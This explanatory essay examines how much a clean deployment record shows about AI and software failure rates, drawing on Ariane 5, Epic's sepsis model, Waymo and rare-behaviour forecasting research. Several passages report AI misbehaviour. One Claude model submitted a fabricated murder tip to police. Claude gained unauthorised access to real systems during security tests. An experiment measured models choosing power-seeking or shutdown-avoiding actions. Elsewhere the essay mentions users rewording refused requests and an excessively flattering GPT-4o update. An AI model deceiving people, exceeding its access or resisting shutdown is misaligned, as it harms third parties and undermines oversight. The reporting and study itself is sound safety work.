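A billion chatbot conversations without a known disaster would not justify using the rule of three to put the disaster rate below three in a billion, even if somebody had checked every conversation.

The conversations are not independent. Millions of people ask for the same recipe or paste in the same instructions, and one person's conversations resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for grouping by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per person and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If ten million people have 100 conversations each and r is 0.1, the billion conversations provide about as much evidence as 92 million independent ones. The correction for copied prompts could be far larger, but nobody outside the company can calculate it.

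People also adapt to the chatbot's responses. Someone who gets a refusal rewords the request and tries again, and someone who finds a wording that works may post it online for thousands of others to copy. The first success therefore makes many more likely, so a long period without failures is poor evidence of how often the chatbot will fail in the week after that success.

A large total may also include few conversations about the subject that matters. If only one conversation in a million was about a particular dangerous substance, a billion conversations would include 1,000 about it. By the rule of three, 1,000 conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate on that subject is probably below about one in 330.

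In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) deal with this by dividing a system's operating conditions into situations and counting results separately for each. For an outdoor system, rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night make eight situations. An engineer adds each new result to the count for its situation, or divides it among several if the conditions were uncertain. The method then combines the separate estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. The researchers tried this on an AI system that detects pedestrians and vehicles in driving footage, and found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate hid.

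A record supports much less when each situation is assessed separately. To support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 in each of the eight situations, an assessor needs 3,000 failure-free uses in each. If night-time storms make up only 1% of use, she has to wait for about 300,000 uses in total.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

An assessor can learn more from a clean record than its length alone shows if they can measure how close the system came to failing. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. A company that asks it once will probably get a harmless answer.

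In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. Most of the team work at the AI company Anthropic. For each query, they measured the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. They could sometimes read this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words, but in other cases they had to ask the same question hundreds of times.

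These small probabilities accumulate over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Most of the danger often comes from a few unusually effective queries, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones than the test did. To predict them, Jones and colleagues took the ten highest probabilities in the test. They converted each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the number of queries expected to include one that bad. The statistics of floods and other extremes suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line, so they fitted a line and extended it.

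For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The line then predicts about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. The company would learn from the first 1,000 queries that the risk would rise sharply with more queries, although it had probably not yet seen a harmful answer.

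In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They tested versions of Claude from 2024, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with results from samples of up to 90,000. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores, not only the highest.

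| Forecast | Average error of the new method | Average error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| How often a query exceeds a set danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1 means that a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a few very bad ones must account for much of the average. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The new method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. An underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

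A second experiment tested the model's choices when no attacker was involved. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. One of the actions would give the model power, keep it from being switched off or copy it elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the questions were artificial, and a model may behave differently when it acts on its own than when it picks from a list.

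This technique is promising for an old chatbot with no training data documentation, because an assessor needs only the model and a realistic set of queries. It is less useful to the hospital, whose model gives the same answer to the same image every time. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and a popular chatbot may receive billions a day. They hope the line continues that far, but nobody has checked. They also assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same mix, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model after release.

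## When the setting or the system changes

A failure-free record supports an upper bound on the failure rate only for the mix of inputs that produced it. If that mix changes, which engineers call distribution shift, the same record may support a much weaker claim, even if the model is unchanged.

Suppose a model has sorted 30,000 X-rays without a failure, and 1% of the patients were children. By the rule of three, its failure rate over all patients is probably below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. But the record includes only 300 children, so the upper limit for them is 3 in 300, or 1 in 100. If a children's hospital then buys the model, the record supports only this second limit, which is a hundred times higher than the limit for all patients.

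The model may be excellent with children, but the record is also consistent with a model that never fails on adults and fails on almost one child in 100.

Smaller shifts weaken the limit less. If the share of children rises from 1% to 10%, the limit for all patients weakens tenfold, to 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the limit weakens by the largest factor by which any group's share has grown. If a group was absent before, that factor is infinite, so the record sets no limit.

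The calculation works only if someone thinks of the right groups. A hospital can easily count patients by age, but it may not know that the model is sensitive to the brand of X-ray detector.

Training data documentation helps here because it would show whether the model was trained on X-rays of children. If the developer's records list 12,000 of them, labelled by paediatric radiologists, the children's hospital has some reason to expect good results. If they list none, the 300 clean readings may have been easy cases. The limit of 1 in 100 is the same either way, but the hospital would start with very different confidence in the model and plan a different amount of testing.

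### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused the system and its software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The Board presumed the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

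While it ran, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that holds values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that high during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the limit. The software was designed to shut the unit down after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

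The engineers had known that seven variables might cause this kind of error, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, believing that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the fault. Schäbe and Braband count 116 missions between 1988 and 2003 and assume the component worked in all of them, but the number would not have exceeded the limit on any of those flights.

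People who insist on documentation can point out that one line stating the highest permitted value would have exposed the problem. The Board praised the programme's documents for their completeness but found that the decision to leave some variables unprotected was effectively hidden from outside reviewers. The unit's specification did not state the limits on its use, and the project partners had agreed to leave out Ariane 5's trajectory. The Board wanted to require a statement of limits for every mission-critical device. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a list of known gaps in its training data.

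But a realistic test would also have found the fault, even without better documents. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers used a software imitation of the unit, partly because they considered the real one already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the original software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

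### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Wide use can look like a good record even when few people have checked the results. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

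They also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

A change of setting explains only part of the gap. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a research institute at the University of Michigan, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that had read how Epic labelled its data could have raised this objection before switching the model on.

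The model's performance also depended on the setting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the same model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on another hospital's good experience could have ended up with a nearly useless model.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 adult visits to four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

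The second version's results still depended on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. The model is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 10% at Emory. A description of the training data would not have shown how fast Michigan's laboratory works.

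### Equal on familiar data, different on new data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models that perform equally well on familiar patients often perform differently on new ones. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. Those models may have learned different rules that give the same results on familiar inputs.

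In one experiment, researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. The models used the same images and design, and differed only in the random numbers that set some of their starting values. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, accuracy varied more between models than it did on the standard test, and the researchers calculated that the smaller number of test images was unlikely to explain this. For two of the models, they also compared how closely the predicted probabilities matched the true frequency of disease. The match was nearly identical for both models on the familiar cameras and clearly different on the new one.

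The effect was larger in an experiment with everyday photographs. Fifty models trained in the same way identified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers made the images heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary test was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated one.

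If a clinic had used one of the eye models for years with the first four cameras, its deployment record would not show how that model handles the fifth. The training data documentation would not show this either, because it would be identical for all ten models. It could warn the clinic that the fifth camera was missing from the training data, but only a test on that camera could show whether the clinic had one of the better models.

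The experiments date from 2020, and the size of the effect varied. For skin conditions, the researchers found some sign that accuracy among darker-skinned patients depended on the random starting values, but they called that result exploratory. They found underspecification in every application they studied, including a larger image model and language models.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

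Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, probably has the strongest deployment record of any current AI system in a safety-critical job. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The record is unusually complete because federal rules require companies like Waymo to report even minor crashes.

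The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police. It also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives separate results for each city.

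| City | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Difference, according to Waymo | Difference in police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |
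| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | Not studied |

The two comparisons use different kinds of crash and different periods, which may explain why San Francisco is Waymo's best city by one measure and a weak one by the other. Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. A claim such as "82% safer" therefore depends heavily on how safely people drive where the cars operate, and might not hold in a city with unusually careful drivers.

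The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most, but little evidence about other conditions. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways, so they cannot show how its cars perform there relative to people. The company also notes that none of its cities gets appreciable snow.

On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents happened on May 18, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo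 then stopped freeway rides for passengers everywhere it offered them. This was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The construction zone incidents show that Waymo's cars had a recurring weakness in a situation that makes up little of their total mileage. Waymo said the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so the ban does not show that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, and it does not cast doubt on the results for city streets.

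Waymo has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a sensible way to build a record in a new setting, because the company can observe the cars' mistakes while a person is there to prevent harm. The hospital could similarly have a radiologist read every image from a new scanner immediately, until it has enough results to trust the model's sorting.

### When the system itself changes

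Waymo also kept updating its software over its 271.3 million miles, so the total is not a record of one unchanged component, which a proven-in-use argument would require. Waymo treats the crash data as a check on past performance and uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new software version is safe enough to release.

An AI model's past record may no longer apply after retraining, even when the developer changes very little. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten eye models that differed only in their random starting values. A company that retrains a model on the same data with new starting values may get one that handles unfamiliar images differently.

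A retrained model can have a better average score and still do worse on some patients. Suppose the old and new models are each tested on 1,000 X-rays, 990 from adults and 10 from children. The old model makes 50 errors, all on adults. The new one makes 45, 40 on adults and 5 on children, so it makes fewer errors overall but gets half of the children's X-rays wrong. A company that compared only the totals would present the new model as an improvement, and a children's hospital would get a worse product under the same name.

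Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, creates a similar problem. Each of the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study fine-tuned the second version of Epic's model on its own patients' data before using it. In effect, they used four related models, so Emory's good result is mainly evidence about Emory's model. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge how the model performs without fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model also becomes one of its developers and should document the data it used, so that it doesn't add to any gaps the supplier left.

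Unlike a model's owner, a customer who uses it over the internet may not know when someone retrains or fine-tunes it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The model had the same name throughout. Many users noticed the change, but they could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy on medical questions.

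A customer can watch for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of inputs every week. If the answers change by more than the model's usual random variation, the old record may no longer apply. Some doubt remains even if they don't, because an update that alters the answer to one input in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of leaving all 500 inputs in a test set unaffected. The test set should therefore include many of the cases where an error would do the most harm.

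A safe record may not apply once a model is given new tools, even if its parameters stay the same. Suppose a company has used a chatbot for two years to draft replies to customers, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. The chatbot occasionally makes up a refund policy, and the employee deletes the sentence. The company then lets the chatbot send emails and issue refunds by itself. It may make up policies no more often than before, but each one now costs the company money. If it can also open web pages and attachments, it will process kinds of text that customers never typed into it. The two-year record is still useful for estimating how often the chatbot makes mistakes in drafts, but it is not evidence that the chatbot can safely send emails or issue refunds without review.

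### How much of the old record carries over

Discarding the whole record after every change would waste useful evidence. If the hospital replaces one of its X-ray machines with a newer unit of the same model, the previous six years of experience are surely still relevant. But giving them full weight would assume that the change made no difference.

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to handle this problem for self-driving cars. The assessor adds one more number, φ (phi), for her confidence that the failure rate in the new city is no higher than in the old one. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software in the same city.

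In the worst case, the imaginary opponent now divides the probability among three cases:

- The car meets its engineering goal in both cities. This case gets θ + φ − 1.
- The car narrowly misses the target in both cities. This case gets 1 − θ.
- The car is almost perfect in the old city but narrowly misses the target in the new one. This case gets 1 − φ.

Clean miles in the old city are evidence against the second case, because a car that misses the target there would probably have failed at some point. Only miles in the new city can rule out the third case, because an almost perfect car would also have a clean record in the old city.

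In their example, an assessor with 90% prior confidence requires 69 million miles without a death in the old city, and the car has already driven them. If she is certain that the new city is no worse, the car needs no further miles. If she is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death in the new city, and if she is 80% certain, it needs about 170 million.

The new city can require more miles than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had good evidence about the car's design for the old city but has only a less certain comparison for the new one. A very long record in the old city can even increase the miles required in the new one, because it makes the opponent's third case relatively more likely. An assessor who has separate evidence about the car's safety in the new city can add it to reduce the miles required.

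Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) developed this approach further in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will continue in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the weather, light and traffic change. They measure experience by counting scenarios, which are short traffic situations from start to finish.

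In their numerical example, difficult scenarios such as driving in rain or poor visibility make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. This gives the assessor reason to be 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. She is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. She wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer.

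With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, her conservative confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is no worse than winter.

The eight-to-one ratio applies only to this example because it depends on the numbers the assessor chose, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not test it on a real fleet. The argument also works in only one direction. A company that had driven in summer could not use it to prepare for winter, when difficult scenarios are more common.

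The assessor's 90% figure is the weakest part of the argument. She based it on a list of difficult conditions, and summer may be harder in ways the list omits, such as more children playing near the road. Ariane 5's engineers would probably have been confident that their reused unit was no less reliable on the new rocket, since they did not connect its fault with the rocket's speed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume the car stays unchanged and leave software updates to future work.

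For the move to a children's hospital, the assessor would need grounds for believing that the model fails no more often on children than on adults. The 29,700 clean readings of adults cannot provide them. Training data documentation might, if it showed that the developer had included many well-labelled images of children. If the documentation is lost and she has no other evidence about children, she cannot justify a high value for φ, and she cannot count most of the adult record as evidence of safety at the children's hospital.

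## Whether failures would have been noticed

The rule of three applies to a count of all failures, but a deployment record contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. If p is the true failure rate and d is the share of failures that lead to a report, each use produces a report with probability p × d. After n uses without a report, p × d is probably below 3/n, so the upper limit on p is about 3/(n × d).

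For 30,000 uses, that limit is 1 in 10,000 if people report every failure. If they report only 5% of failures, it is 1 in 500, which is no better than the limit from 1,500 uses that someone had checked.

The same calculation for the hospital's 300,000 readings, at 50,000 X-rays a year, gives these limits:

| Share of harms reported | Upper limit on the harm rate | Harmed patients that the clean record cannot rule out |
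|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | One every two years |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | One a year |
| 5% | 1 in 5,000 | Ten a year |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 a year |
| 0% | None | Any number |

Ten harmed patients a year would add up to 60 over six years. If each had a 5% chance of leading to a report, the hospital would still have about a 5% chance of receiving no reports.

The record gives no clue to d, so the safety officer needs separate evidence of how well the staff catch errors.

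An average detection rate can also mislead her. Suppose the staff would trace 90% of harms from missed collapsed lungs to the model, because those patients get worse within hours, but only 2% of harms from missed early tumours. The clean record would then put an upper limit of 1 in 90,000 readings on harm from missed collapsed lungs, but only 1 in 2,000 on harm from missed tumours, or up to 25 patients a year.

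### Why failures escape notice

A missed diagnosis looks like the normal course of a disease. Many lung cancers are advanced by the time anyone finds them, so doctors have no particular reason to suspect the software. A false alarm is much easier to notice, because the radiologist opens an image marked as urgent and finds nothing wrong. An error log that staff fill in as they work will therefore tend to contain many false alarms and few misses.

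In lending and hiring, rejected applicants usually never learn the reason, so they can't tell a sound decision from a faulty one. A lender can tell from missed repayments that a model accepts bad borrowers, but it can't tell from its records that the model rejects good ones, because it doesn't see whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

Small biases show only in aggregate. If a hiring tool passes 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women, no single rejection looks odd. An analyst would need about 1,560 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual statistical test. An employer with 200 applicants a year would need more than 15 years to collect that many.

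Sometimes a system's own action removes the evidence of whether it was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. An analyst has to use the car's data to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, and different simulations may give different answers.

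Other failures are hard to miss. When a driverless taxi hits another car, there is damage and usually a witness, and the operator has to report the crash. The argument that a long safe record can make up for missing documentation is therefore much stronger for driverless taxis than for software whose mistakes look like bad luck.

### Reports to the FDA

The FDA collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report if they wish.

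In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Hospitals were also less likely to report the more serious problems, which weakens the assumption that serious failures would be reported even if minor ones were not. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, so the share may be higher today. But the FDA still warns against calculating failure rates from MAUDE, its database of device reports, because the reports are incomplete and nobody knows how often each device is used.

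For about twenty years, the FDA let certain manufacturers file summaries of known problems outside the public database. When the agency released them in 2019, they covered about 5.7 million incidents.

The main study of AI devices in the database is *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports on about 950 devices authorised from 2010 to 2023, in what they call the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors AI devices after sale. They concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging whether the devices are safe and effective, partly because entries are missing or vague.

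The reporting categories also fit AI poorly. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a manufacturer promises that its model detects 90% of collapsed lungs, the model meets its specification even when it misses one in ten. A hospital that sees one miss can't tell whether it is among the expected 10% or a sign that detection has fallen to 70%, so it may reasonably decide there is nothing to report.

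Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for the 36 AI devices that had any, of which 458 were about malfunctions, 30 about injuries and one about a death. Radiology devices made up 77% of the FDA's list of AI devices in July 2025 (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025), and the most worrying failure of a device that reads images is a wrong reading, which the patient cannot see and the doctor may never discover. The 30 injury reports are therefore weak evidence of how many patients these devices have injured.

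### How European guidance ranks complaints

European regulators had to decide how much a history of complaints proves about an older product. When the EU replaced its medical device directives with a stricter regulation, manufacturers of devices already on sale needed clinical evidence that met the new rules. In April 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national regulators, published MDCG 2020-6 to guide these manufacturers. It ranks twelve kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

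The guidance ranks high-quality clinical investigations first and second, high-quality registries third, and complaints and incident reports seventh. Because of the limitations of reporting, it does not generally regard complaints and incident reports as a high-quality source, but it considers them useful for spotting trends. It also accepts that a large volume of such data, collected within a robust quality system, can support a claim of safety.

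Unless the technology is well established, the guidance calls for evidence from at least the fourth rank for implants and the riskiest devices. Their manufacturers could not rely on a lack of complaints alone, however long it had lasted.

The ranking partly supports relying on deployment records. A registry of real patients ranks just below a clinical investigation, and complaints rank above laboratory tests, which come last. The regulators therefore object specifically to records that depend on someone deciding to complain.

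### Looking for failures instead of waiting for reports

A registry avoids that problem by enrolling patients when they receive a treatment and following them whether or not anyone suspects a fault. It also includes the patients who did well, so an analyst can calculate a failure rate. Breast screening programmes similarly look for women who had a clear scan but developed cancer before the next one was due, and specialists can then re-examine the earlier images.

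The hospital could do this on a small scale by choosing 3,000 past patients at random, checking their later diagnoses, and asking a radiologist to reread the original X-ray of anyone who became seriously ill. If this review would catch every harm and finds none, it supports an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the harm rate. The full record of 300,000 readings supports the same limit if staff report only 1% of harms.

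The safety officer could also estimate how many errors the staff miss by comparing two independent lists. Suppose the radiologists' log contains 20 of the model's errors, a search of cancer records finds 30, and six appear on both lists. The log contains six of those 30 errors, or 20%. If it contains the same share of all errors, there were about 100 in total, and about 56 are on neither list. However, obvious errors are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the log look more complete than it is. The true total would then be higher than 100.

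This kind of follow-up costs money and loses track of patients who move away or change hospitals. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes a cheaper arrangement for AI devices whose unpredictable output could harm patients. Manufacturers would periodically rerun their existing test data to check that a device still performs as before, and health systems would pool results in registries that can reveal harmful trends. Rerunning old test data would detect a change in the model but not in the patients, so problems caused by a change in patients would have to be found through the registries.

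On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures and data sources people rely on, what should trigger a closer look, and how users affect the results. The comment period ended on December 1, 2025. The agency presented the request as a basis for discussion, not as draft guidance, so the request gave manufacturers no new duty to look for failures.

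### Which kind of failure occurred

Even a complete count of failures can mislead an assessor if it does not show their type. Salako and Muhammad study this for software that makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a self-driving car should brake. Such software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They found that whether the log distinguishes these types makes no difference when there have been no failures, but can make an enormous difference after a single one.

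In a simplified example, suppose the safety officer thinks her model is one of two kinds. A good model fails once in 10,000 readings, nearly always with a false alarm, and misses a serious condition once in 10 million. A bad model fails once in 1,000 readings, and half of its failures are misses. She is 90% confident that hers is good, and then it fails once.

If the log records only "one failure", a bad model was ten times as likely as a good one to produce it, and her confidence falls to about 47%. She then needs about 3,400 further clean readings to become 95% confident. If the log records the failure as a miss, the ratio is 5,000, her confidence falls to about 0.2%, and she needs about 10,300 further clean readings.

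The gap is much wider in Salako and Muhammad's example. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that a car's safety monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor makes roughly 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. If the log doesn't record the kind of error, about 10 billion more clean decisions appear to restore 95% confidence. If it does, she needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. The higher figure applies only if she has grounds to believe that even a good monitor occasionally makes each kind of error. If, for all she knows, a good monitor never makes the kind she has just seen, no number of clean decisions is enough.

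These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real car. The assessor with the untyped log used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which is supposed to give the lowest defensible confidence, but only for the evidence and statistical model that the assessor supplies. Leaving out the type of failure changes both, so the result can be too optimistic even though every step was cautious.

Salako and Muhammad offer a remedy for logs that don't record the type of each failure. The assessor calculates her confidence for every possible combination of failure types and keeps the lowest result. With two failures of unknown type, she would try two false alarms, two misses, and one of each. This is safe but can be very pessimistic, so it is better to record the type when each failure happens.

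### Incident reporting for general-purpose AI

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 73 gives them at most 15 days after becoming aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for a widespread breach of fundamental rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For AI in medical devices, separate device rules cover the reporting of harm to health, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights.

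Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have their own duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice gives its signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also look for incidents, for example in news reports and research papers, and make it easy for users to report them.

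All these deadlines start when the provider becomes aware that its system was involved. A provider that investigates carefully will therefore have more to report than one that hardly looks, and an outsider comparing the two may conclude that the careful provider's product is more dangerous. The code's duty to search for incidents partly corrects this, but only for signatories and their most advanced models.

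In October 2026, the White House told AI companies that they must notify it of security incidents and correct them, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), which reproduces coverage by AFP and Axios. The immediate cause was a disclosure by Anthropic.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

The disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip, writing as someone who might have seen a suspect.

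The police could not have reported the incident because they did not know about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

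Anthropic judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and a tip that landed in a spam folder did little damage. But for ten weeks this test would have counted as incident-free, and it still would if the company had kept no logs or never gone back to read them.

Anthropic has since built software to detect and block such actions. According to Slashdot, the software blocked every case in the report when the company tested it. Because the company designed it to catch this kind of behaviour, the test does not show what share of unfamiliar failures it would catch.

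An earlier investigation shows that the failures people find depend on which records they search. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what a model did, and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search had left out some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January.

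Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding nothing more in a search like this is much better evidence than a lack of complaints, especially because the search did find the incidents already known. The evidence is still imperfect. Anthropic reports that one of its new monitoring methods would have missed the most worrying of the four, and that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

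### How far the absence of observed harm supports a claim of low risk

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, to be low. Part of its case is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier Claude models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause trouble, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. The reason based on earlier models is close to an argument from a deployment record, but the owner of an undocumented model could not offer the one based on knowledge of training.

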